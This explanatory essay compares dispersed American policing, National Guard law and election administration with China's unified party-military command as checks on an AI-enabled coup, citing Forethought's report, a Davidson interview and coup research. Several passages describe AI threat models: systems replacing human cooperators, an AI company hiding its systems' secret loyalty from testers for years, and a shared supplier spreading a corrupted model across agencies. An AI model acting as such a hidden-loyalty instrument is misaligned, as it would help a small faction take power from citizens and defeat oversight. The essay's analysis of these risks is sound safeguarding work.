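# Divided American policing and China's unified security command as checks on an AI-enabled seizure of power

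## What seizing power means and how the two systems differ

The United States and China organise their police and soldiers at home in nearly opposite ways, as Chicago and Chongqing show. In Chicago, the mayor directs the city police, an elected county sheriff commands a separate force of deputies, the governor of Illinois commands the state police and (in ordinary times) the state's National Guard, and the president commands federal agents and the regular armed forces. Each of these officials answers to a different electorate, and none can dismiss another. The president can federalize the Guard, taking command of it from the governor, and send in regular troops, but only where a statute allows it. In Chongqing, the city police answer to both the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing and the city's Communist Party committee. The People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that deals with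 unrest, has answered since 2018 only to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping also commands the army. Party leaders in Beijing can replace the officials in both chains of command.

Political scientists have long studied how dividing or unifying security forces affects coups. Coups have always needed many people to carry them out, or at least to stand aside, but advanced AI might let a much smaller group use machines instead. Would such a group find it easier to capture a country with about 18,000 police agencies, 50 governors and thousands of election offices, or one where every armed body answers to the same leadership? The American system is dispersed and the Chinese system is a unified hierarchy, though neither label fits perfectly. The American armed forces have a single chain of command under the president, so the country's dispersion is mostly in its police, Guard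 units and elections.

### Seizures of power and self-coups

A seizure of power means taking or keeping control of a national government by force, threat or plainly unlawful means. The definition includes keeping control because the person who breaks the rules often already holds office. In a self-coup, the sitting head of government seizes power by removing the limits on his own office, for example by shutting the legislature or using force to stay on after losing an election. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) treats illegality and coercion as essential to a self-coup. These features distinguish it from what the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which a leader weakens the checks on his power slowly and often legally.

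Scholars usually define an ordinary coup more narrowly. The definition that Pion-Berlin and colleagues borrow from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne covers illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Unlike "seizure of power", it leaves out a president who attacks his own legislature and a company executive with no state office, one of the people that writers on AI and coups worry about most.

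The best-known American example, though disputed, is Donald Trump's effort to stay in office after the 2020 election, which Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue was a failed self-coup. He pressed Justice Department officials to say there were irregularities in the vote, pressured election officials in states such as Georgia and Arizona, and lobbied his vice-president to reject the results. On 6 January 2021 he urged a crowd towards the Capitol, which it stormed during the count of electoral votes. Other observers have called the attack a riot, an insurrection or a legitimate protest. The label "self-coup" depends on the president's own part in it, since an insurrection comes from people outside the government.

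The base rate of self-coups depends heavily on how a researcher defines them. Pion-Berlin and colleagues identified 31 self-coups in a dataset of 943 coups and self-coups between 1949 and 2019. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, found 147 between 1950 and 2022, and set aside another 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. *Incumbent takeovers*, a dataset article with a broader concept and a longer period (1918 to 2019), lists 495 cases of leaders expanding their own power, in 132 countries.

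In the data that Pion-Berlin and colleagues assembled, self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 cases under dictatorships and in 2 of 7 under presidential democracies. This is weak evidence that dispersed command protects against self-coups, because seven cases are very few and the comparison sorts countries by type of regime, from which we can infer little about who commands their police. Pion-Berlin and colleagues attribute the difference between success and failure to whether the military backed the leader.

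### Taking power and holding it

Soldiers may back a coup that most of them dislike because they expect it to succeed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explains how this happens in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a problem of shared expectations. Nobody in uniform wants to fight their own side, so each unit tries to end up with the winner and guesses who that will be by watching the others. The plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they gather the top commanders in a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the claim becomes more believable.

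A minority can win this way. Davidson gives the example of a plotter backed by a tenth of the army, when most of the rest would prefer the incumbent. The majority would prevail if its members knew each other's preferences, but speaking up is dangerous while the outcome is uncertain.

Holding power is different from taking it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread that the soldiers couldn't make the country function. They had needed other soldiers to stand aside when they took power, but to hold it they needed large numbers of civilians to keep working.

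In the United States, a faction might win over the key commanders in Washington within a day and still face governors, police chiefs and county clerks who carry on as before. In China, party leaders can fill nearly every comparable post, so a faction that controlled the top might gain control of most of the rest, provided that officials accept the new leaders as the party's leaders. Davidson also told AXRP that powerful AI could weaken the check that worked in Ghana if machines can do the jobs of people who refuse to cooperate.

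### What an AI-enabled coup is

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a very small group using highly capable AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, uses the term this way. It concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at strategic planning, weapons development, cyber offence and similar work, which it says would go far beyond the AI available when it was published in April 2025. The plotter could be a general, a president or the head of an AI company. A coup is AI-enabled if the systems replace human supporters or give the plotters an advantage that nobody else can match, so drafting a proclamation with a chatbot would not qualify. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that Claude Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic judged too dangerous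 for public release, already shrinks the coalition that plotters would need for "targeted disruption". This is a narrower claim, because disrupting a government falls well short of controlling one.

### Three kinds of faction

A faction is a small group acting in its own interest. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely people to stage an AI-enabled coup. Widening the military category to include police and intelligence chiefs gives three kinds of faction: an incumbent leader and his circle, insiders in the security services, and people who control AI systems. These factions start from different positions, so an arrangement that obstructs one can help another.

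An incumbent already has lawful command of part of the state. A US president commands the armed forces and the federal agencies, but to seize power he would need local police and state election officials to cooperate, or at least not to interfere, and most of them have no obligation to him. China's leader already heads every chain of command. Davidson told AXRP that rulers in countries like China and Russia have in effect completed the first half or more of an executive coup, and that in China the last steps might amount to cementing the existing system. The word "self-coup" therefore fits China awkwardly. The remaining limits on Xi lie mostly inside the party, and a unified hierarchy helps him remove them.

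The same hierarchy is much less useful to a security insider. A Chinese general or police minister commands people whose careers depend on leaders above him, and those leaders can dismiss him too. His best hope is to take over the top leadership or to give orders that subordinates believe come from it. If he succeeds, he controls an apparatus built to obey. An American police chief has far more freedom from superiors but far less to gain, because he would control only one department. American generals command much larger forces, but Davidson describes their troops as strongly loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues are too. By Singh's logic, that confidence is a large part of the protection, because a soldier who expects the others to refuse has little reason to join.

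People who control AI systems begin with no troops. Any power they have over a state comes through the systems its agencies buy and rely on, which an organisation chart may not show. Ten thousand independent police departments offer little protection against a hostile supplier if they all use the same product. A common dependency is a system, supplier, data source or funder that many nominally separate agencies rely on. A unified hierarchy can create one with a single procurement decision, though it can also order a single inspection. Davidson thinks a company would find it technically harder to seize power than a president would, because the company would have to hide its systems' loyalty from testers for years, whereas a president could openly demand loyal systems as his right as commander-in-chief.

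Which country is easier to capture depends on who is trying to capture it, and the few available estimates don't settle the question. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it by supposing that a couple of necessary steps each had about a 40% chance, then wondered whether it should be higher because either a president or a company could seize power. He gave no number for China but judged the risk of an executive coup there to be very large. That judgement concerns the incumbent and doesn't cover whether a rival general could displace Xi.

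### Four questions for comparing the structures

Four questions make it possible to compare the two countries for each faction in turn.

1. How many commanders must comply? This includes those who must act and those who only have to do nothing. Davidson's version for an automated army is that a tenth of the machines could suffice if the other nine-tenths respond to a constitutional crisis by staying idle. A large number of independent forces therefore protects a country only if some of them would actually step in.

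2. Who can replace them? A refusal counts for much less if the person who refuses is out of a job by evening. An American president can remove a general but can't remove a governor, while Beijing can replace a provincial police chief. AI belongs under this question too, because a machine that takes over a soldier's work takes over his chance to refuse.

3. Who can resist from an independent base? An independent base means money, legal authority, staff or voters that the faction doesn't control. The state election officials whom Trump pressed in 2020 had one, since he could telephone them but had no power to dismiss them. Someone may also have a secure post and no means of stopping anything, so the strength of the base needs examining as well as its existence.

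4. How fast does a failure spread? The failure might be a captured office, a false order that people believe, or a corrupted piece of software. In a hierarchy, an order from the top reaches everyone quickly, and so does a correction from the top. Among separate agencies a failure should stay local unless a common dependency carries it. Forethought makes the equivalent point about AI development: if one centralised project supplies the whole government and military, a hidden loyalty or a shared security flaw in its systems would be present everywhere at once.

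The answers can conflict. Seizing power in a country might require very few commanders to comply and still be hard for an outsider, because one vigilant leader can replace all of them.

Defenders of American federalism argue that force divided among many authorities is hard for anyone to seize. The argument goes back to James Madison, who wrote in *Federalist* No. 46 that the states and their militias could resist an overreaching national government. The Chinese Communist Party holds, in its old doctrine that the party commands the gun, that force is safe from factions only when one leadership controls all of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their report for Forethought that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group seize power under either system, because both depend on human cooperation that AI would make unnecessary. Some of their remedies still rely on dividing control,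 such as buying military AI from several independent suppliers and preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

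## The case that America's divided forces are hard to capture

Most police officers and election officials in the United States work for a city, a county or a state, and no federal official can appoint or dismiss them. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a faction in Washington would have to persuade, replace or bypass a very large number of people who don't owe it their jobs, and that the attempt would be slow and public enough for others to stop it. They don't claim that this makes a seizure of power impossible.

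### Who commands the police

*Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott 2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies with about 788,000 full-time sworn officers, who have general powers of arrest. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' page for the census still listed no later edition in August 2026. *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison 2026) counted about 134,000 federal officers in the 2023 fiscal year, excluding the armed forces. The two counts are five years apart, so together they give a rough picture.

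| Employer | Agencies | Full-time officers | Share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local police departments | 11,824 | 465,891 | 51% |
| Sheriffs' offices | 3,051 | 192,380 | 21% |
| Main state police agencies | 49 | 60,451 | 7% |
| Campus, transit, tribal and other special forces | 2,617 | 68,843 | 7% |
| Federal agencies | 88 | 133,798 | 15% |

If anything, the table overstates the federal share. The federal count includes prison and probation officers, while the state and local count leaves out jail deputies who lack general arrest powers. More than a third of the federal officers work for Customs and Border Protection. The FBI has about 14,000, while New York State alone has nearly 69,000 state and local officers.

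The federal share may have grown since then. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) announced in January 2026 that it had expanded from 10,000 to 22,000 people, but NOTUS reported in *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem's Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents* that federal personnel data showed a net gain of only 5,368. Even 12,000 more officers would raise the federal share to only about 16%.

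The number of agencies overstates how dispersed American policing is. About 40% of agencies have fewer than ten officers. The 80 largest employ 29% of all state and local officers, and the 1,268 with at least 100 officers employ nearly two-thirds. A faction seeking control of most officers could therefore focus on far fewer agencies, though these would still answer to hundreds of different mayors, councils, governors and voters.

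Unlike most police chiefs, nearly all sheriffs are elected, generally one to a county. Some states let the governor suspend or remove a sheriff for misconduct, but the president has no such power in any state. A sheriff who refuses a federal request therefore risks little beyond losing the next county election.

The president can't simply give these officers orders either. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not compel state or local officers to carry out a federal programme. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, had challenged a law that made local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that federal power would grow "immeasurably" if Washington could press the police of 50 states into its service at no cost to itself. Under this rule, which lawyers call the anti-commandeering doctrine, Chicago's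 mayor can refuse if the president asks the city's police to break up a protest.

Congress can get round the doctrine by attaching conditions to its grants, which a city that depends on the money may accept. But Congress itself must set those conditions, in clear terms. In 2017 a federal judge in California blocked an order by President Trump to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement, largely because Congress had never authorised that penalty. Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman discuss the case in *Federalism for the Worst Case* (2020), a law review article that makes the fullest modern argument for federalism as a barrier to authoritarian rule. They admit that a captured Supreme Court could easily narrow or abandon the doctrine, since it has little basis in the constitutional text. They think the doctrine helps but isn't essential, because even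 a police chief with a legal duty to obey Washington would make countless decisions that nobody there could supervise.

Justice Stephen Breyer doubted in his *Printz* dissent that the rule protects the states at all. Germany and Switzerland let the national government rely on regional officials to enforce national law, and he argued that this can leave the regions stronger because the national government needs fewer officials of its own. Landau and colleagues think he is right about Germany but not about the United States, because American states, unlike German ones, don't take part directly in national lawmaking, and the federal government already has a large bureaucracy. Dropping the rule now would give a president the state police in addition to the federal officers he already has.

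### The National Guard and the use of troops at home

A governor has much less control over the National Guard than a mayor has over the police, because the president can take command of the Guard. In his *Joint Session Testimony* to Vermont's legislature, Gregory Knight (2026) described the three legal statuses in which Guard members serve, two of which are named after the parts of the US Code that govern them.

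| Status | Commander | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | No |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | No |
| Title 10 | President | Federal government | Yes, unless another law makes an exception |

On state active duty, Guard members are state employees who mostly respond to disasters and civil disorder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses*. State law decides when a governor may or must call them. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *National Guard Mobilization* (2026) explains that the governor of Kansas must in certain cases call out the Guard to defend the state or help civil authorities enforce the law. Under Title 32, the federal government pays and the governor stays in command. Under Title 10, the troops become federal soldiers and, as Knight told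 the legislators, lose their state militia status until the federal service ends. Some states also keep small defence forces, which the president can't federalize.

The District of Columbia is an exception. It has no governor, so the president always commands its Guard. The Justice Department has long maintained that these troops can do police work in their militia status without violating the Posse Comitatus Act. Willing governors can also send Title 32 troops to the District, as several did in 2025. A president can therefore put soldiers on the capital's streets even if other officials refuse to help, and the capital is where someone plotting to seize power would most want them.

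Three statutes settle most of what a president can do with troops elsewhere in the country.

Section 12406 of Title 10, the U.S. Code's provision on the *National Guard in Federal service*, lets the president federalize Guard units when there is an invasion or rebellion, when there is a danger of either, or when he is unable to execute federal law "with the regular forces". He decides how many troops he needs. FindLaw's text of *10 U.S.C. § 12406* shows that the orders go "through the governors" or, in the District of Columbia, through the commanding general of its Guard. Lawyers spent much of 2025 disputing what "regular forces" means, whether a governor must agree, and whether troops called up under this section may do police work.

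The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The act covers the National Guard only after the president has federalized it, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters. Guard soldiers under a governor's command can make arrests if state law permits, but they generally can't once they are federalized.

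The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use both the regular armed forces and the Guard. A state can request his help against an insurrection. He can also act without a request when he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The same is true when violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that their state can't or won't protect. He must first issue a proclamation telling those involved to disperse. The Act mostly leaves it to him to judge whether these conditions exist.

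Presidents have rarely deployed the National Guard without the governor's approval. Trump's deployment of about 4,000 Guard troops to Los Angeles in June 2025 was the first such case in sixty years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. But presidents had held back mostly out of habit, and the statutes would have allowed more. The argument that dispersion makes American forces hard to capture is strong for police but weak for soldiers.

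### Who runs elections

State and local officials run every American election, including the one for president. They register voters, print ballots, hire poll workers, maintain the voting machines and count the votes. In most states, counties or towns do this work under a state official or board that voters elect or state politicians appoint.

The Constitution divides power over elections between the states and Congress, and the division depends on the office. For Congress, each state legislature sets the "times, places and manner" of voting, and Congress can override nearly all of those rules. The Supreme Court said in 2013 that Congress can write a complete code for congressional elections. For the presidency, each state appoints electors in the way its legislature chooses, and Congress sets the day on which they vote. The text is less clear about how much further Congress can go, though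 courts have tended to treat the two kinds of federal election alike. States control elections to their own offices almost entirely, subject to constitutional bans on discrimination in voting. None of these provisions gives the president power to make the rules.

A faction that controlled Congress as well as the White House could also rewrite many of the rules for federal elections. *Printz* might not stop it from directing the officials who apply them, because the Court left open whether election administration is an exception to the ban on commandeering. Each chamber of Congress also judges disputes over its own members' elections, and the two chambers meet together to count the electoral votes. Landau and colleagues think that overturning results at that late stage would be a clumsy way to rig an election unless the result was very close.

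The case rests more on the labour of taking over elections, though some of the sums cited weaken the point. Wisconsin's 2014 elections cost $9.7 million, which the federal government could easily afford. It would be harder to replace thousands of trained officials who know the local rolls, have the keys to the buildings and hold the legal authority to certify a result. These officials are often openly partisan, and the United States does less than many democracies to insulate them from politics. The protection comes from their belonging to different parties and answering to different voters.

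### From Madison's militia to the power to refuse

James Madison made a version of this argument in *Federalist* No. 46 (1788), estimating that the United States could support a standing army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. A hostile federal army would face state militias of nearly half a million citizens, led by officers they had chosen and state governments they trusted. By his figures, the states would outnumber the army by more than fifteen to one.

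That ratio reversed long ago. The country had 1.33 million active-duty service members in 2025, according to USAFacts' *What is the National Guard and what does it do?*. That is well above the number of state and local police officers, and the soldiers are far better armed. The largest state Guard, in Texas, has about 22,000 members, and the president can federalize them. If the regular army followed a faction's orders, sheriffs would not defeat it even if they joined forces.

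But Madison also described resistance without fighting. State officials could refuse to cooperate with federal officers and put legal obstacles in their way, and an attack on one state's authority would be a signal of "general alarm" to the others. In *Federalist* No. 51 he argued that officials would resist if they had personal reasons to defend their own offices, a principle he expressed as "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Under that condition, dividing power between two levels of government, and then again within each, gives the people a "double security".

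Landau and colleagues base their version of the argument on staffing. They observe that leaders who dismantle democracies tend to go after the courts, the police and the election authorities, because whoever controls these can punish opponents and protect friends. In most countries the national government can act against all three. After surviving a coup attempt in 2002, Hugo Chávez broke up the Caracas metropolitan police, then Venezuela's largest force, which answered to a mayor who opposed him. He also created a national police. In Hungary, the Fidesz party was able to change electoral laws and institutions very quickly after winning a single election.

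An American president with a friendly Congress could pack the Supreme Court, pressure federal civil servants and choose compliant federal prosecutors. But he couldn't dismiss the states' more than 11,000 judges or the about 78,000 people in their prosecutors' offices. By comparison, there were 860 federal judgeships in 2010 and some 11,000 people in federal prosecutors' offices in 2007. A presidential pardon also covers only federal crimes, so he couldn't promise his helpers complete immunity, and those who also broke state law would risk state prosecution if the plan failed.

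The claim that federal police were just over a tenth as numerous as state and local police in 2008 exaggerates the imbalance, because its figure of 1.1 million state and local officers includes civilian staff. There was about one federal officer for every six sworn state and local officers, the same ratio as in the more recent counts. That gap is still large enough to support the argument.

Numbers and job security would matter little if state officials did not want to resist, and modern parties are a problem for Madison's theory that they would. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that American officials are more loyal to their party than to their institution, so Congress checks a president of the other party and indulges one of its own. The same may well be true of governors. Landau and colleagues reply that with 50 states, the party out of power in Washington will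 almost certainly govern many of them. Its governors and attorneys general have strong reasons to resist, and partisan hostility makes them harder for a president to buy off. On this view, about half the states may fail to resist any given president, but the rest should still do so.

They promise only delay, and accept that a determined president with support in Congress would probably succeed given enough time. Delay gives an opposition the chance to regroup, or an election the chance to remove him. They are writing mainly about erosion over years, which they think American institutions otherwise resist badly. A slow process for replacing state judges would do little to hinder someone who planned to seize power in a week.

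Against that kind of attempt, publicity probably matters more than delay. In Naunihal Singh's account, a coup's success depends on whether the plotters can make everyone believe they have already won. That is easier where one headquarters speaks for all the security forces. In the United States, 50 governors and thousands of mayors and sheriffs can contradict a false claim of victory within minutes, each to an audience that knows them. A hesitating colonel can learn from the governor of Illinois that the outcome is still open, even if the state's police never fight.

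In ordinary politics, cities have sometimes refused to cooperate with federal law enforcement. Federal agencies depend far more on local police than local police depend on them, according to *Federalism as a Check on Abuses by Federal Law Enforcement* (2025), a brief from the Brennan Center, a liberal-leaning law institute in New York. Since the 1970s, the federal government has extended its reach through joint task forces, which give local officers federal powers, money and intelligence, but cities can withdraw from them. Portland, Oregon, took its officers out of an FBI terrorism task force in 2005, after the FBI denied the mayor the clearance he needed to supervise them. The city rejoined ten years later on a promise of more openness and left again in 2018. San Francisco suspended its participation in 2017, and Oakland withdrew in 2020.

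Atlanta got federal body camera policy changed after it pulled its officers from federal task forces. In 2019 an officer on one of these task forces shot an unarmed fugitive. The officer wasn't wearing a body camera, which Atlanta's rules required and federal rules forbade. When the federal government wouldn't make an exception, Atlanta withdrew all of its task force officers, about 25 of them. Several Minnesota agencies took their officers out of a similar task force. Within a year the Justice Department let local officers on task forces wear cameras.

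These cases involve small numbers and low stakes, and a dispute over body cameras is weak evidence of how a police chief would behave with soldiers outside his building. But the cases do show that local officials can withdraw without anyone's permission and that federal agencies notice the loss. The brief also describes the limits of local control. States can decline to help federal officers, but the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places valid federal law above state law, bars them from obstructing lawful federal operations. An officer who joins a task force may also escape the control of the city that pays him, since his own chief often can't find out what he is doing. The same worry applies to 287(g) agreements.

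### What many refusals are worth

An illustration with invented figures shows why defenders of dispersion put so much weight on the number of commands. Suppose a faction needs *n* separate commands to comply, and each complies with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that they all comply is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5, that probability is 0.5 with a single command and about 0.001 with ten.

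The words "whatever the others do" are carrying nearly all of that result. Suppose there is also a probability *c* that some shared cause makes every command comply at once. It might be a forged order that everyone believes, or a fault in software that they all use. The probability that all of them comply is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

because either the shared cause operates or it doesn't and the commands decide separately. With *c* at 0.1 and the other figures unchanged, the answer is about 0.10, a hundred times higher than before. Adding more commands hardly helps. With 18,000 of them the probability would still be 0.10, since it can never fall below *c*. Someone who wanted to make the country safer would do better to look for shared causes than to create another police department.

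The model can also account for party loyalty. If the ten commands form two party blocs of five, and the members of each bloc always act together, the probability that all ten comply is 0.5², or 0.25. That is half the probability for one command, but about 250 times the probability for ten independent ones. The argument from federalism therefore depends heavily on the two parties not wanting the same thing.

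The model leaves out a lot, most importantly that a faction may not need every command. If any five of the ten are enough, the faction succeeds about 62% of the time. If it needs three particular commands, perhaps the ones around the capital, it succeeds one time in eight, no matter how many other forces there are. The true *p* could also be high, because for many commands "complying" may only mean staying in barracks, which is easier to obtain than active help. If *p* is 0.9 instead of 0.5, ten independent commands all comply about 35% of the time.

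The commands aren't equal in size either, and their decisions affect each other. In Singh's account, commanders watch one another before they choose, so an early refusal or surrender could make another more likely. That makes the outcome less predictable than *p*ⁿ suggests, in both directions. The model also treats a refusal as final, but it isn't if the faction can replace the person who refuses.

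### The price of local independence

Federalism has also sheltered authoritarian rule in the United States. From the 1890s until the 1960s, Southern state governments kept most of their Black citizens from voting, and local police and courts enforced segregation and often tolerated or joined in racist violence. Edward Gibson's *Boundary Control* (2012) and Robert Mickey's *Paths Out of Dixie* (2015) treat these states as authoritarian governments inside a national democracy. Gibson compares them with Argentine provinces and Mexican states, and finds that local strongmen survive by keeping conflict local, because their opponents are weak without outside help. Police, courts and election offices that are independent of the national government are very useful for shutting out that help.

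Landau and colleagues concede that the ban on commandeering can make such abuses harder to end, because Washington can't order state officials to enforce constitutional rights. They claim only that American federalism guards against the capture of the whole country, not that it is good on balance. A segregationist governor could terrorise people in his own state, but he had no authority over the police in other states.

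Local and national power were never fully separate. Gibson stresses that local rulers defend themselves by gaining influence in the capital, and Southern senators did block civil rights bills for decades. A national faction could in turn rely on friendly states for Guard troops under Title 32 or for voting rules that favour it. The law professors Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq consider the overall effect of federalism uncertain because anti-democratic laws can spread from state to state. Landau and colleagues answer that a movement that has to work state by state moves slowly and can't enter states its opponents control. On national capture, this seems right to the extent that those opposition states remain secure, which depends partly on how a president uses his emergency powers.

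The president's powers to deploy troops within the country and take command of a state's National Guard helped to break segregation. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower invoked the Insurrection Act, took command of the same Guard units and sent in paratroopers, and the students went to school under their protection. Making governors completely safe from the president would require giving up these powers. But a president could also use them against a governor who was defending an honest election.

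## The case that China's single hierarchy is hard for a faction to capture

A Chinese provincial leader who defied Beijing as Faubus defied Washington would have no troops of his own, and Beijing could replace him the same day. Defenders of the system consider this its great strength. Mao Zedong laid down their doctrine, that the party commands the gun, in 1938, in a country that had suffered for years from warlords with private armies. A faction needs a base, such as a loyal regiment, a province or a police ministry. The party's leaders try to deny it one by choosing every senior commander, having other officials watch him and dismissing him if he builds a following.

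The argument only covers factions below the top leader, since he is the one who does the choosing.

### Who commands the police and the soldiers

The party supervises civilian law enforcement through its political-legal commissions. The central commission oversees the courts, the prosecutors, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) and the Ministry of State Security, which is the main civilian intelligence service. Provinces, cities and counties have their own commissions under the local party committee. The commissions set priorities and settle disputes between agencies, but they don't command soldiers.

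China has about two million civilian police, roughly twice the American total for four times the population. Most work for local bureaus under dual leadership, as in Chongqing. The bureau above gives professional direction, while the local party committee has much of the say over money and appointments. So the police are less centralised than "hierarchy" suggests. *Who Commands the Gun?* (Wuthnow 2022), a study of the armed police by a US National Defense University researcher, notes that localities kept firm control of the civilian police even while Beijing was taking the armed police away from them.

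The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands both the People's Armed Police (PAP) and the regular armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which has about two million people on active duty. The Central Guard Bureau, which protects the leaders and their offices, draws its officers from the army but works for the party's General Office rather than the CMC. The General Office also handles the leaders' documents and schedules. An army garrison and PAP units guard other parts of the capital.

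| Force | Approximate size | Who commands it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian police | 2 million | Local party committees and higher police bureaus, up to the MPS |
| People's Armed Police | More than 500,000 | CMC |
| People's Liberation Army | 2 million | CMC |
| Central Guard Bureau | Unpublished | The party's General Office, with the army |

Half a million is a better estimate of the PAP's size than the 1.5 million often given in press reports on its December 2017 reorganisation. Yang (2016), in *The Chinese People's Armed Police in a Time of Armed Forces Restructuring*, put the last reported strength at 660,000, and Wuthnow puts it at "more than 500,000" after the reform. These two figures are consistent because the reform moved the PAP's firefighters, forestry troops and hydropower engineers to civilian ministries, though it also brought in the coast guard. The reform could not account for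 the loss of a million people, so the press figure probably repeats an old and much looser estimate.

### How Beijing took the armed police away from local officials

When China set up the PAP in 1982, it belonged to the public security system and local authorities had wide discretion over its use. Deng Xiaoping wanted this because he thought Mao had concentrated too much power at the centre. Over the next 35 years, Beijing reversed the decision.

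The force performed badly during the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and in 1995 the central government took more control over its personnel, though local officials still directed it in emergencies. A 1997 directive limited how many armed police each level of government could call out. Under one local plan, a city government could activate a squadron of fewer than 100, and the provincial police department could activate fewer than 300. Activating 300 to 1,000 required the approval of the province's party committee and government.

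Local officials still kept misusing the force. Wuthnow describes units that collected taxes, enforced the one-child policy and helped seize land illegally. In December 2005, armed police killed more than a dozen villagers in Shanwei, Guangdong province, after a land dispute. A 2009 law removed county authorities' power to mobilise the PAP and discouraged using the force in minor disturbances.

In the largest change, which took effect on 1 January 2018, the party gave the CMC sole authority over the PAP. Until then the CMC had shared that authority with the State Council (China's cabinet), and local officials down to the prefecture, the level below the province, could call out units themselves. Local officials lost that power, and police officials lost their seats on the party committees inside PAP units. Operations, budgets and the size of the force became military decisions, as Wuthnow explained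 in an earlier monograph, *China's Other Army* (2019).

A local government that wants armed police must now ask for them. The PAP Law of 2020 lets civil authorities request help with security at major events, unexpected public disorder, terrorism and rescue work. A province can request its provincial contingent, and a prefecture can request the detachment based there. None of the county plans that Wuthnow read describes a direct channel, so counties probably have to ask through a higher level of government. Units that arrive join a command body set up by the local government, and Wuthnow concludes that officials down to the prefecture can still take command in some circumstances. The published rules leave open how far that command goes, including whether a local police bureau could direct armed police against protesters or authorise deadly force, and how long it may keep them.

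The law also makes an exception for major disasters, terrorist incidents and other serious threats to public safety. In these cases PAP units may "report while acting", which means they can act before their superiors approve. The exception wasn't in the early drafts. It leaves PAP officers some discretion, because the law doesn't define the threats precisely.

Wuthnow compared two dozen emergency plans issued since the reform and found that local governments had interpreted it differently. A county in Jiangxi gives the local PAP squadron a seat on its emergency committee, while a county in Guizhou only mentions the PAP as a force it could use under "relevant guidelines". Shanghai's plan for railway accidents is unusually specific, bringing in the PAP when more than three people have died. Many other plans have no threshold, or have officials ask for help "in times of necessity". His sample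 is small, he chose it partly by what was available online, and the internal rules on deployment are secret. He expects some officials to ask late, because requesting troops would show their superiors that they have lost control.

The party may find slow responses acceptable because a provincial leader who wanted to use armed police against a rival, or against Beijing, would now have to persuade officers whose budgets and careers depend on the CMC. The "report while acting" clause would help him only if those officers were already on his side. But under the reform, a faction able to issue orders in the CMC's name would control both the army and the armed police without needing anyone at the State Council.

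### What research on coups predicts

James Quinlivan's article *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examined how rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected themselves from their own officers. They gave the most sensitive commands to relatives or members of their own sect or tribe. They built a second army beside the regular one and set several security agencies to watch the officers and each other. The second army had to be loyal, close to the capital and strong enough to fight whatever units the plotters could bring there quickly, but it didn't have to be able to win a civil war.

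Chinese leaders do some of this through party discipline instead of kinship. A political commissar of about equal rank serves beside each senior commander to make sure that he follows the party. A colonel who planned to march on Beijing would have to win over his commissar or remove him, and keep the plan hidden from the military's discipline inspectors.

Erica De Bruin tested counterbalancing with data on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, in a 2018 article and her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). Coup attempts failed more often where the ruler had armed bodies outside the army's command. These forces complicate the plotters' planning, and their members have reason to resist an army takeover that may take away their status or jobs. But she did not find that such forces discouraged officers from trying. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler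 created a new one, as soldiers resented the rival or moved before it grew strong. The Ghanaian officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 complained about the favours he had shown his presidential guard.

Her findings don't support the 2018 reform. Before it, an army commander who wanted the PAP to help, or to stay in barracks, had to deal with the State Council and the police ministry. Now the army and the PAP both take orders from the CMC. Some counterbalancing survives, because the PAP keeps its own headquarters and the Guard Bureau and the civilian police remain outside the CMC. The reform makes it harder for a provincial boss to misuse armed police, but it probably also helps someone at the top of the military neutralise them.

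Sheena Greitens, in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), describes a dilemma that every autocrat faces in designing his security services. An autocrat who fears a coup divides them into rivals and staffs them with a narrow group he trusts, but one who fears the public does better with a unified service that recruits widely, because it collects better information. Comparing Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule, she finds that fragmented and exclusive services use more violence, largely because they know less about the people they police. A unified service is more efficient, but whoever captures it can turn a powerful force against the ruler.

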